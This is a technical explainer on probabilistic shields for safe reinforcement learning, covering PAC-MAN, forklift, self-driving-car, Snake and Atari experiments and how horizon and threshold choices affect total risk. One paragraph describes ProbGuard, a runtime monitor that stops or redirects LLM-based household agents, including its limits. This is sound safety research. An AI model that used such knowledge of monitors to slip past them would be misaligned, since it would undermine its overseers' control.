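In the second case study, the agent drives a forklift in a warehouse. It fetches packages from the shelves and takes them to the exit, while other forklifts do the same. Some corridors are too narrow for two forklifts to pass, and the area near the exit is especially crowded because they all have to go there. The agent earns 20 points for loading a package and 20 for delivering it, and loses 1 point per step. It earns 500 points for delivering all the packages and loses 500 for a collision.

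Since most of the danger is near the exit, Jansen and colleagues computed the shield only for the crossings closest to it, and the agent could take any available action everywhere else.

| Crossings with a shield | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 303 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 |

Shielding the first four crossings raised the win rate by 43 percentage points, and shielding the next four raised it by only 12. Shielding more than eight had very little effect. A partial shield can therefore save a lot of computation if someone knows which places are dangerous. But with eight crossings shielded, the agent still failed to finish in 29% of episodes. Since shielding more crossings hardly helped, something other than missing coverage must have caused the remaining failures. The short horizon and the separate treatment of the other forklifts are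 obvious candidates.

### Weakening the shield when the agent gets stuck

A strict shield can prevent the agent from finishing its task. If a ghost stays near the last dot, the shield may keep PAC-MAN from reaching it indefinitely while he loses a point at every step. Jansen and colleagues therefore have the shield lower δ by a small amount ε when the agent stops making progress, which may allow more actions. Once the agent makes progress again, δ returns to its old value. This requires no new model checking because the table already contains the risk of every action. The designer must define progress, for example as the share of dots collected.

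Lowering δ often won't help under the final version's rule. If PAC-MAN can wait in a corner at zero risk, the rule blocks every risky action until δ reaches 0, which switches the shield off. Under the first version's rule, lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.90 in the same situation raises the highest allowed risk from 0.05 to 0.10.

Jansen and colleagues also proposed a way to prevent such situations. If the shield cuts off every route to a desirable state, the designer groups the blocked actions by route. An optimization program then unblocks at least one action from each group, choosing the ones that miss the threshold by the least in total. The final version of the paper no longer includes this proposal.

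Könighofer and colleagues note that a learning algorithm that is certain to converge on an MDP also converges with a shield, as long as the shield stays the same. Repeatedly changing the threshold δ during training removes this guarantee. They still describe adaptive thresholds as useful, because a shield can become stricter when the agent starts to approach unsafe regions and more lenient as the agent becomes more skilled.

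### An absolute threshold for a self-driving car

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) presents a similar shield with an absolute threshold. Jansen and colleagues describe it as independent work, although it cites the first version of their paper. The agent drives a car that has to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, where it may meet another car and a pedestrian. The agent can brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate.

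The shield allows an action if the probability that the car can still reach its goal without a collision is above 0.9999. This corresponds to an absolute threshold of λ = 0.0001, with no limit on the horizon. If no action meets the threshold, the shield falls back to the safest one.

Positions and speeds are continuous, so Bouton and colleagues divided them into steps of 2 metres and 2 metres per second (1 for pedestrians). This gave 204 states for the agent's car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. For positions and speeds between these steps, the shield uses a weighted average of the values at the nearest steps. Bouton and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold to compensate for the resulting error.

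A joint model of the agent's car, the other car and the pedestrian would have had more than 23 million states. Instead, they solved the problem once with only the other car and once with only the pedestrian, and allowed an action if it passed both tests. If no action did, the agent braked hard. They call this suboptimal because it ignores how the other car and the pedestrian interact. For instance, the other car always yields to the pedestrian, which may give the agent a chance to turn. Unlike PAC-MAN, the agent always has a safe action in this scenario, hard braking, so solving the two problems separately is much less dangerous.

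The results come from 10,000 simulated runs per policy:

| Scenario | Collisions without shield | Collisions with shield | Steps to goal without shield | Steps to goal with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.63% | 0% | 22.7 | 17.2 |
| Car | 0.20% | 0% | 14.8 | 22.4 |
| Car and pedestrian | 0.96% | 0% | 22.2 | 28.5 |

The shield prevented all collisions but slowed the car whenever there was another car. A hand-written set of driving rules was slower and less safe than the shielded agent, with collisions in 3.62% of runs and an average of 42 steps in the scenario with both.

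To test the shield without a trained agent, Bouton and colleagues also let the car choose at random among the allowed actions. It took 76 to 87 steps on average to reach the goal but never collided. They had tried and failed to get the same safety from penalties alone. When they raised the penalty for a collision to 5 times the reward for reaching the goal, the car stayed where it was.

Zero collisions in 10,000 runs is strong evidence that the shield works, but not that the risk is below 0.0001. If the risk of each run were exactly 0.0001, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no collisions. Bouton and colleagues expect that collisions may occur in more runs. They also state that the trained policy satisfies the property with the chosen probability, but limiting the risk of each action separately does not guarantee this in general.

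*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) uses the same kind of threshold and also falls back on the safest action. The agent trains on a simple standard scene, and the method breaks more complex traffic into such scenes.

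## Two-player Snake: a shield computed during play

The shield for PAC-MAN's largest maze took five and a half hours to compute because it covered every situation in which he might have to choose a direction, including many he would never meet. An online shield makes a similar calculation during the game, and only for the next choice. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested one on a two-player version of the computer game Snake in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), and added experiments in a longer version of the paper, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

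The method works because many agents don't have to decide at every step. A service robot that enters a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the other end. Meanwhile, a computer can work out how risky each of the next corridors is, so the list of allowed corridors is ready when the robot arrives. Könighofer and colleagues contrast this with Li and colleagues' model predictive shielding, which checks the agent's action only once the agent has reached the state, and switches to a backup policy if the check fails. Checking at that point can cause delays.

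Online shielding assumes that the designer supplies the transition probabilities and that they stay the same, whereas Brorholt and colleagues estimate them during training.

### Building a small model on the way

Könighofer and colleagues define a decision location as a place where the agent has a choice, and a task as the path from one decision location to the next. Each task is a single action in the model, however long the path is. A decision state is a state in which it is the agent's turn and the agent has no task left to finish.

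The other agents keep moving while the agent travels, so nobody knows in which decision state it will arrive. The procedure therefore covers every move they might make:

1. The agent chooses a task and sets off.
2. From the present state, the program builds an MDP of everything that can happen until the agent arrives and for h turns afterwards. Until the agent arrives, only the opponents make choices, with known probabilities. After that, the agent chooses too.
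3. Storm computes the risk of each task that the agent could choose next.
4. When the agent arrives, the shield blocks the tasks that are too risky.
5. If an opponent chooses a new task before then and there is enough time, the program repeats the calculation from the new state.

Each state of this MDP consists of each player's position, the steps left in each player's task, whose turn it is, and the number of turns so far. Since the number of turns only goes up, no state can occur twice, so one backward pass through the states gives the exact risks.

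Each opponent chooses its tasks with probabilities that depend only on its own location. Unlike PAC-MAN's ghosts, it doesn't react to the agent. Könighofer and colleagues expect that more complex opponents would be harder to model but would hardly slow down the calculation.

The risk of a task t is a weighted average over the states in which the agent may arrive:

$$\mathrm{risk}(t) = \sum_{s} \Pr(s) \cdot \mathrm{risk}(s,t)$$

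Here Pr(s) is the probability of arriving in state s, and risk(s, t) is the risk of choosing task t there. If a collision is possible before the agent arrives, its probability counts towards the risk of every task. The shield then applies Jansen's relative threshold δ. The longer version also offers an absolute threshold λ, with the safest task as the fallback.

### An example with one opponent

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the setting with a small grid in which the agent, A, must not collide with an opponent, E:

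```
5   .  .  .  .  A
4   .  #  #  #  .
3   .  .  .  .  .
2   .  #  #  #  .
1   E  .  .  .  .
```

    1  2  3  4  5
```

The decision locations are the four corners and the two junctions at the ends of the middle corridor. At the left junction, (1,3), the possible tasks are to go up to (1,5), down to (1,1), or right to (5,3).

The paper doesn't give any probabilities, so suppose that E goes up from (1,1) with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. From (1,3), it goes up or right with probability 0.5 each. It always goes right from (1,5) and up from (5,1). The agent moves first in each turn, and the horizon is four turns after it arrives.

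The agent has just decided to go down to (5,3), which takes two turns. By then, E will be at (1,3) with probability 0.6, or at (3,1), halfway along the bottom corridor, with probability 0.4. From (5,3), the agent can go left, down, or back up.

If E is at (1,3), going left is dangerous because E enters the same corridor from the other end with probability 0.5, and neither can turn round inside it. Going up or down is safe, because the agent will know where E went by the time it has to choose again. If E is at (3,1), going left or up is safe, but going down makes a collision at (5,1) certain.

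| Next task | Risk if E is at (1,3) | Risk if E is at (3,1) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Down | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 0.05, the shield allows the agent only to go back up. The relative rule gives the same result for any δ above 0.

However, E chooses in the first turn, when the agent still has one step to go. If E goes up, it will certainly be at (1,3) when the agent arrives. The recalculated risk of going down is then 0, so the shield allows that too. If E goes right, the shield allows the agent to go left as well as up. Recalculating takes little computation, because only the starting state has changed and the program can reuse earlier values.

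Könighofer and colleagues present this recalculation as an optional improvement, but without it the shield can also be too lenient. Suppose E went right from (1,1) with probability 0.04 instead of 0.4. The average risk of going down would then be 0.04, below the threshold of 0.05. In one case out of 25, the agent would arrive at (5,3) with E at (3,1), and the shield would still allow it to go down, even though this would certainly cause a collision.

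This could be avoided with almost no extra work. The model checker already computes the risk for each arrival state to get the average, so the shield could store these risks separately and use the ones for the state the agent actually reaches. The abstract of the longer version describes roughly this method, but the formal definition uses the average.

Counting collisions on the way can also make the relative rule too lenient. Suppose the agent has an unavoidable 0.2 probability of colliding before it reaches the junction, where one task is safe and another has a risk of 0.2. The total risk is 0.2 for the safe task and 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.36 for the other, so with δ = 0.5 the shield allows both. Without the risk on the way, it would allow only the safe task.

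### Computing times in Snake

In two-player Snake, each player steers a snake through corridors, and the first to eat all the apples of their own colour wins. A snake that runs into the other's body loses, so a player can also win by cutting the other off. The decision locations are the crossings between corridors. For each snake, the model records the positions of the head and tail and the crossings that the body covers, which together determine where the rest of the body is. The game colours each corridor on a scale from green to red to show its risk.

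Könighofer and colleagues measured 200 calculations for snakes of length 10 and 15 with horizons from 10 to 29 steps:

| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 steps | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| 20 steps | under 1 second | about 3 seconds |
| Close to 30 steps | over 10 seconds | minutes |

If each corridor takes at least one second to cross, there is enough time to compute a shield with a horizon of 17 steps. In a factory, where a robot may need minutes for a single task, even a horizon close to 30 steps would be practical.

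The times grow exponentially with the horizon because a longer horizon also makes the model larger. The snakes can reach more crossings, and each crossing multiplies the number of possible routes. On a fixed model, value iteration takes only twice as long when the horizon doubles. If the longest time is about 1 second at 17 steps and 3 seconds at 20, it grows by roughly 44% per step and would reach about 80 seconds at 29 steps, which is consistent with the measurements.

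Könighofer and colleagues also give an upper limit on the number of states, which is proportional to

$$h \cdot l^{n_a} \cdot l^{n_e}$$

where l is the length of the snakes, and n<sub>a</sub> and n<sub>e</sub> are the numbers of decision states that the agent and its opponent can reach within h steps. Each additional snake adds another factor of this kind. The real numbers are probably much lower. If each snake could reach three crossings, increasing the length from 10 to 15 would raise the limit more than elevenfold, but the measured times hardly changed. One likely reason is that the calculation starts from the snakes' present positions, so most of the bends in their bodies are already fixed.

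### Learning to play with a shield

The first agent, like the PAC-MAN agent, used approximate Q-learning, but with only one feature, the distance to the next apple. It earned 10 points for each apple and 50 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat. During training, it chose at random 60% of the time. The shield had a horizon of 15 steps and allowed only the corridors with the lowest risk.

With the shield, the agent never lost through a collision during training, and it earned high rewards from the start. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while an agent trained and tested without a shield won 54. The comparison favored the shield because the agent had no information about the other snake and so could not learn to avoid it.

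The later experiments used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. The network received the map and the positions of both snakes and the apples, so these agents could learn to avoid collisions by themselves. Könighofer and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, each on a different map. A conservative agent earned 30 points for each apple and 100 for winning by eating them all, but nothing for cutting off the other snake. A reckless agent earned only 10 points for each apple but 100 for any win, which encouraged it to get close to its opponent.

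They trained each kind for 270,000 steps in four ways: without a shield, with a shield at λ = 0.01, and with an "informed" shield at λ = 0.01 or λ = 0.5. An informed shield also penalizes the agent 100 points for each blocked action, so the agent can learn that the action is bad without trying it.

All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded ones. For the conservative agent, the informed shield with λ = 0.5 did slightly better than the shields with λ = 0.01. The stricter threshold kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

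After training, the reckless agents played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield at λ = 0.01:

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

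Most agents trained with a shield collided more often after the shield was removed than agents trained without one. The penalties from the informed shields helped, but not enough. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent has difficulty learning from these penalties because they can come long before the collision they are meant to prevent.

With the shield on, none of the reckless agents lost through a collision, and all four won between 906 and 925 games. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Adding a shield after training therefore worked about as well as training with one. The main benefit of a shield during training was fewer accidents while the agent learned.

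### Computing in advance or during play

An offline shield must store the risk of every action in every decision state, while an online shield needs only the small model for the next decision and can delete it afterwards.

It is less clear which kind of shield takes less computing time. Könighofer and colleagues compare their times of around a second with the roughly six hours for PAC-MAN's largest maze, but the six hours were for a whole shield and the second is for a single decision. The PAC-MAN calculations averaged less than 0.2 seconds each, although they used a shorter horizon and treated each ghost separately.

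They also estimate that computing an offline shield for Snake with a horizon close to 30 would take days, because there are thousands of decision states and each would need more than 10 seconds. At 10 seconds each, 5,000 states would take only about 14 hours, but the 269,426 calculations for PAC-MAN's largest maze would take a month.

An online shield avoids this wait but repeats its calculations whenever the agent returns to the same situation. If each of the 270,000 training steps in the deep Q-learning experiments was a decision, the online shield made about as many calculations in one training run as the offline shield did for PAC-MAN's largest maze. Over several runs, an offline shield could well need less computation, if its table fits into memory.

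With the online shield, the agent can start immediately, even on a map that nobody has analysed before. But someone still has to supply the probabilities of the opponents' moves. Heck and colleagues mention "dynamic" shields, which avoid the need for a ready-made model by learning an approximate one while the agent trains.

Könighofer and colleagues say they can't guarantee a maximum computing time, so the agent may reach the next decision before the shield is ready. They therefore recommend online shielding only where the agent can wait and the average time between decisions is longer than the average computing time. A warehouse robot can stop at the end of a corridor to wait for a result, but a car on a motorway can't. Even the robot may not be entirely safe while it waits, because the other robots keep moving and the model doesn't include the pause.

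The method is also poorly suited to environments where every state is a decision state, like the grid where a drone chooses a direction in every cell. The agent would have almost no time between decisions, and the model would grow very quickly because every step adds a new choice.

### Monitoring language-model agents

*ProbGuard* (2025), originally called Pro2Guard, applies probabilistic model checking at runtime to agents that use a large language model to plan their actions. It describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it learns how often one situation follows another, which gives a Markov chain, similar to an MDP but without a choice of actions. The model checker PRISM uses this chain to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe, and the monitor intervenes if the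 probability is below a threshold θ. In simulated household tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, reached an unsafe state in 40.63% of runs without the monitor. With θ = 0.9, which corresponds to λ = 0.1, stopping the agent reduced this to 2.60%, but also reduced task completion from 59.38% to 10.42%. When the monitor instead prompted the agent to reconsider, 14.07% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.74% of tasks. Because the Markov chain has no actions, it gives a single risk for the current situation, whereas a shield uses a risk for each action. It also assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recorded runs. The household experiments used only 30 of these per task, far fewer than a formal guarantee on the accuracy of the probabilities would require.

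## How far ahead to look

The shields described so far use very different horizons. The PAC-MAN shield covered ten steps, which may have been too few to avoid encirclement. The Snake agents trained with a horizon of 15 steps, and the shield for the self-driving car had no limit. The horizon matters as much as the threshold, because changing it can change which action counts as safest.

### A corridor and a detour

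Suppose a robot has to choose between two routes and cannot turn back afterwards. The corridor is safe for three steps. On the fourth step the robot crashes with probability 0.5, and after that there is no more danger. On the detour, the robot crashes with probability 0.01 at every step for as long as the run lasts, so the risk within h steps is

$$1 - 0.99^h$$

The table shows what an absolute threshold of λ = 0.05 and a relative threshold of δ = 0.5 allow:

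| Horizon | Risk of corridor | Risk of detour | λ = 0.05 allows | δ = 0.5 allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.030 | both | only the corridor |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.039 | only the detour | only the detour |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.059 | only the detour (fallback) | only the detour |
| 69 | 0.5 | 0.5002 | only the corridor (fallback) | both |
| unbounded | 0.5 | 1 | only the corridor (fallback) | both |

With a horizon of 3, the relative shield forces the robot into the trap. The corridor has zero risk within three steps, so the rule blocks the detour for any δ above 0. The robot would be better off without this shield, since it could then choose the detour. The absolute threshold allows both routes.

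With a horizon of 4 or 5 steps, both rules allow only the detour. With a horizon of 6 or more, the detour's risk also exceeds λ, so the absolute threshold blocks both routes. The robot then takes the detour if the fallback is the safest action, but never sets off if the fallback is an emergency stop.

As the horizon grows further, the corridor's risk falls relative to the detour's. From 29 steps on, it is at most twice the detour's, so the relative rule allows the corridor again. At 69 steps the corridor becomes the less risky route, and the fallback for the absolute threshold now sends the robot into it.

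The calculation behind this reversal is correct. A robot that stays on the detour for 20 steps crashes with probability 0.18, but one that stays for 200 steps crashes with probability 0.87. Which route is safer depends on how long the run will last, and neither threshold accounts for that length.

### What changes with a longer horizon

How strict an absolute threshold is depends on the horizon. A limit of 0.05 within 5 steps permits a steady risk of about 1% per step, but the same limit within 100 steps permits only about 0.05% per step. Lengthening the horizon without raising λ therefore makes the shield stricter. With a relative threshold, a longer horizon can make the shield stricter or more lenient, as in the corridor example.

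Without a finite horizon, the risk often tends to 1. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an event with a tiny probability at every moment will almost certainly happen eventually. They conclude that an unlimited horizon would make a probabilistic shield almost as conservative as a classical one. For a drone with a rotor that may fail at any moment, every action has a risk of 1 in the long run, so no action meets the threshold.

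Depending on the fallback, the shield can instead allow every action. This happens if the fallback allows the safest action and any that tie with it, because all the actions have a risk of 1. The relative rule has the same effect. The shield would not even block flying straight into a wall, since that also has a risk of 1.

Longer horizons also magnify errors in the model, which is another reason why Jansen and colleagues chose a finite one. If the model misplaces at most a fraction ε of the probability at each step, the risk within h steps can be wrong by up to

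$$h \cdot \varepsilon$$

If the true probability of a crash on the detour is 0.011 per step instead of 0.01, the computed risk is too low by 0.004 for a horizon of 4 and by 0.03 for a horizon of 50. With no horizon, a tiny error can make the result worthless. If the model gives the detour a crash probability of 0 per step and the true value is one in a million, the computed risk is 0 and the true risk is 1.

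Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, guard against such errors when they compute a shield from a fixed set of recorded data. They replace each transition probability with an interval, wide enough that, with high probability, every interval contains its true value. The shield then uses the highest risk consistent with the intervals.

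This protection makes long horizons more restrictive. If the detour's crash probability is known only to lie between 0.005 and 0.015, the risk of crashing on the detour within four steps could be as high as 0.059. With λ = 0.05, the shield would block the detour at a horizon of 4, the shortest one that includes the crash in the corridor. More data would help, but estimating this one probability to within 0.005 with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 observed steps on the detour by Hoeffding's inequality, which Galesloot and colleagues use for their intervals.

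Finally, a longer horizon takes more computation, especially if the program builds a new model for each decision, as in Snake.

### Experiments with different horizons

Brorholt and colleagues varied the horizon of their shield from 6 to 200 steps and kept the threshold at 0.05. They trained 100 agents for each setting. The effect was largest in the environment with two roads and in the one with the gravity well:

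| Horizon | Two roads: unsafe episodes | Two roads: reward | Gravity well: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

The two roads, each 100 steps long, are a longer version of the corridor. With a horizon of up to 75 steps, the agent took the dangerous road just as it did without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, violations stopped.

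Most of the danger on that road must therefore come late. If it were spread evenly, a total risk of 40.1% would mean about 0.5% per step, or about 6% within 12 steps, and a shield that looks 12 steps ahead would already have blocked the road.

Near the gravity well, safety improved gradually as the horizon grew, but the agent earned less reward. With a horizon of 200, it earned almost none. The same threshold is a stricter limit over a longer horizon, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from looking further ahead. A horizon of 50 with a lower threshold might have done as well.

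In the other three environments, the horizon hardly affected safety. In two of them, between 3.1% and 4.9% of episodes were unsafe, whatever the horizon. In the third, where one aircraft has to avoid another, episodes end after 20 steps, so a longer horizon adds nothing.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a shield that predicts danger with a learned model instead of a model checker. The tests used horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps in simulations on flat and uneven ground, with random errors in the actions and sudden pushes. At every horizon, the agent did better with the shield than without it. With a horizon of 1, the agent failed more often under strong disturbances. With a horizon of 50, it was sometimes too cautious, which lowered the reward and in some cases the success rate. A horizon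 of 25 gave the most consistent results.

### Three to five steps in Atari games

A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can prevent accidents that are avoidable until the last moment, but not those that become unavoidable much earlier. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) tested how many accidents such a shield can prevent. They wrote 43 safety properties for games on the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console, such as not losing a life or not letting a gun overheat. Every agent they tested, including some of the best available at the time, violated many of these properties.

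Before each action, their shield tries out sequences of actions in the emulator, the program that runs the game, instead of using a probabilistic model. It blocks any action that has no safe continuation for H steps. The games are deterministic once started, so the shield finds out whether a safe continuation exists and doesn't need to compare a risk with a threshold. If no action has a safe continuation, the shield allows the agent's own choice.

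A bound of three steps was enough for the simplest properties. In the game *Assault*, for example, the gun overheats if the player fires too often, and the player can prevent this by not firing just before it would overheat. In the main experiments, which used a bound of five steps, two agents satisfied all of the simplest properties without further training. But one of these agents violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield.

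In *Bowling*, for example, one property requires the ball to hit at least one pin, but the throw that causes the ball to miss happens hundreds of frames before the miss. A shield with a bound of five steps would not intervene until the ball is about to pass the pins.

A bound of several hundred steps was infeasible because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the bound. With 18 actions, there are 5,832 sequences of three steps, about 1.9 million of five, and 3.6 trillion of ten. The shield usually needs to try only a few, because it first checks what the agent would do anyway and looks for alternatives only if that leads to a violation. Value iteration avoids the exponential growth by treating all sequences that lead to the same state as one. But it needs a model of every state, and the console's 128 bytes of memory alone can take 2<sup>1024</sup> different values.

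*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a learned model of the game and trains "safety critics" to estimate the danger beyond the last simulated step. The shield can then look further ahead without longer simulations, but it relies on the critics' learned estimates for everything past that step.

### Rules for choosing the horizon

Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the duration of the mission, the expected battery life, or the time a safety procedure requires. For online shields like the one in Snake, they also recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision locations.

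The minimum horizon would have kept the robot out of the corridor. If the robot can make decisions only at the two ends, the horizon must cover the whole corridor, including the fourth step. The rule helps little with a drone that can change direction in every cell, because its decisions are only one step apart.

For such a drone, the time needed for a safety procedure is a better guide. If the drone takes eight steps to stop, the shield has to detect an obstacle at least eight steps ahead. The horizon needed depends on how long the agent takes to get out of danger. If the robot could turn round after its first step into the corridor, a horizon of 3 would be enough to prevent the crash. The dangerous point would be three steps away after that first step, and a shield with λ = 0.05 would send the robot back. It could then take the detour. A relative shield would also send the robot back but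 would still block the detour at the entrance, so the robot would go in and out of the corridor forever.

Mission duration and battery life give much longer horizons than the time needed for an emergency landing. Suppose one step takes a second, an emergency landing takes 10 seconds, a flight takes 10 minutes, and the battery lasts 30 minutes. The three rules then give horizons of 10, 600 and 1,800 steps. With λ = 0.05, the first horizon allows a steady risk of about 0.5% per step, the second 0.009% and the third 0.003%. The designer therefore has to choose the threshold and the horizon together.

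Value iteration can help a designer choose a horizon, because computing the risk for the longest horizon also gives the risk for every shorter one. The designer can plot an action's risk against the horizon and look for jumps, like the one from 0 to 0.5 in the corridor. But on Brorholt's dangerous road, a plot that ended at 75 steps would not have revealed the danger.

### A moving window or a fixed deadline

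"Within h steps" can mean two things. Most shields use a moving window, which covers the next h steps from the agent's current state. The alternative is a countdown to a fixed deadline, so if a mission lasts 100 steps and the agent has taken 90, the shield checks only the remaining 10.

The difference matters if the designer sets the horizon to the duration of the mission. Suppose the robot has to choose between the corridor and the detour with 10 steps of a 100-step mission left. Over those 10 steps, the risk is 0.5 in the corridor and 0.096 on the detour. A moving window of 100 steps gives the detour a risk of 0.63, most of it from steps after the mission ends. Both routes exceed λ = 0.05, and the fallback picks the corridor, although it is about five times as dangerous over the remaining 10 steps. The same problem arises if the window is set to the life of a full battery, because the window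 is too long once the battery is half empty.

A countdown needs a separate table of risks for each number of steps left. Value iteration produces these tables anyway, so the countdown mainly requires extra storage, with 100 tables instead of one for a mission of 100 steps.

However, a countdown doesn't cover anything that happens after the deadline. With three steps left, the corridor has zero risk, which is correct if the robot then switches off. But a drone could reach the deadline in mid-air, flying towards a wall. To prevent this, the safety property can also count failing to land by the deadline as a violation. A moving window has no fixed deadline, since every step brings one more future step into view, but it still has to be long enough for the agent to react.

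### When no horizon is necessary

An unbounded horizon is sensible if the danger ends, because the designer doesn't have to guess how long the run will take. Suppose the detour takes five steps and leads to a charging station, where the run ends. Its risk is then 0.049 for every horizon of 5 or more, including an unbounded one. With λ = 0.05, the shield allows the detour and blocks the corridor at any horizon, and the ranking never reverses.

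Bouton's self-driving car could do without a horizon because its task ended once it had crossed the intersection. Galesloot and colleagues also use an unbounded property, which requires the agent to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. An agent that never arrives also violates this property, so waiting forever doesn't satisfy it.

The danger can also end while the run continues, if the agent can reach a place where it can stay safe. The drone in the three-state model could do this by hovering in open air. If hovering carried even a small risk at each step, the drone's risk without a horizon would be 1.

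Heck and colleagues use an unbounded horizon to limit the probability that a violation ever happens in a run. They assume that at least one policy meets this limit ν from the initial state. For the robot with the endless detour, the safest policy is to enter the corridor, which carries a risk of 0.5, so no shield could enforce a lower limit.

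## Why a limit on each action does not limit the total risk

An agent can fail in a third of its runs even if a shield with λ = 0.1 blocks every action whose risk exceeds 0.1. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a model in which the agent takes four steps. At each step it can choose action A, which never fails, or action B, which leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next step.

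The risk of B is 0.1 at every step, because an agent that survives B can choose A from then on. B therefore always passes the threshold. But an agent that chooses B four times fails with probability

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.344$$

None of the four risks is wrong. Each assumes that the agent will make the safest choices afterwards, and this agent doesn't.

Suppose the limit of 0.1 is meant for the whole run, and an agent that has already survived one B is about to choose B again. Könighofer and colleagues describe three ways to respond. The shield could allow B, since the agent can still keep the risk from this point on to 0.1. It could allow B only if the agent has not chosen it before, which keeps the total at 0.1 but requires memory. Or it could always block B, which works here because A is always available, but in other models a shield this strict can block every action even though safe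 policies exist.

They allow B because, they argue, a shield that counts past risks blocks actions over dangers the agent has already escaped. This is reasonable if the limit covers only future risk. But the people who set a limit often care about how many runs end in an accident. If the agent chooses B at every step, about 344 of 1,000 runs will fail, while most people would expect a limit of 0.1 to allow no more than 100.

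### What the limit does guarantee

A limit on each action does imply a weaker bound on the total. The risk of an action includes the probability that it leads straight to an unsafe state. If the risk is at most λ, the agent gets through the next step safely with probability at least 1 − λ, whatever happened before. It therefore gets through T steps with probability at least (1 − λ)<sup>T</sup>, and the probability of a violation within T steps is at most

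$$1 - (1-\lambda)^T$$

An agent that always chooses B reaches this bound exactly, so there is no better one that depends only on λ and T. It grows quickly with the length of the run:

| Threshold λ | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.642 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.182 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

The self-driving car with λ = 0.0001 took about 22 steps to cross the intersection when it met one other car. The bound therefore permits a collision in about 0.22% of runs, 22 times the threshold.

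A designer could derive the per-action limit λ from a whole-run limit ν by setting λ = 1 − (1 − ν)<sup>1/T</sup>. For ν = 0.1 and T = 4 steps, this gives λ ≈ 0.026. The shield then keeps the total risk below 0.1, but it blocks B at every step, even though the agent could choose B once without exceeding that limit.

The bound also requires every executed action to pass the threshold. It can fail when the shield uses its fallback, because even the safest action may then have a risk above λ. In the corridor with a crash on the fourth step, for example, a shield with λ = 0.05 and a horizon of 3 lets the robot enter and then has to fall back on the only way forward. The robot crashes with probability 0.5, although the bound for four steps is 0.185.

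A shield may have to use its fallback often. In the aircraft environment of Brorholt and colleagues, most of the time no action met the threshold of 0.05, so the shield used its fallback. With the default settings, the final policies led to a violation in 8.3% of episodes.

### The relative threshold is both too loose and too strict

A relative threshold doesn't limit the total risk either. Heck and colleagues give an example with three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can choose between a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.1. At the third, it fails with probability 0.1 whatever it does. The safest policy therefore has a total risk of 0.1.

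At each of the first two steps, the risky action has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19. This is less than twice the lowest risk, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it both times. An agent that takes the risky action both times fails with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 0.271, which is 2.7 times the lowest possible risk. With ten such steps instead of two, the shield would still allow every risky action, and the total risk could reach 0.686.

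Without a horizon, one can derive a bound for this rule too. An allowed action raises the lowest achievable risk by a factor of at most 1/δ on average, so if that risk is m at the start, the probability of a violation within T steps is at most

$$\frac{m}{\delta^T}$$

For m = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, this already exceeds 1 after four steps and says nothing.

If m is 0, however, the bound is 0 for any number of steps. The rule then allows only zero-risk actions, as it does wherever such an action exists. In Könighofer's chain, A has zero risk, so the shield blocks B at every step for any δ above 0. The rule therefore forbids a total risk of 0.1 in this chain, although it allows 0.271 in the other model.

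Heck and colleagues prove that no δ strictly between 0 and 1 avoids these problems. For any such δ and any whole-run limit ν in the same range, they construct two small models. In the first, the shield blocks an action although no policy in that model could exceed the limit. In the second, it allows an action whose risk alone exceeds the limit. With δ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, for example, the safest action in the second model might have a risk of 0.1 and the other a risk of 0.14. The shield allows the riskier action because its risk is less than twice the lowest.

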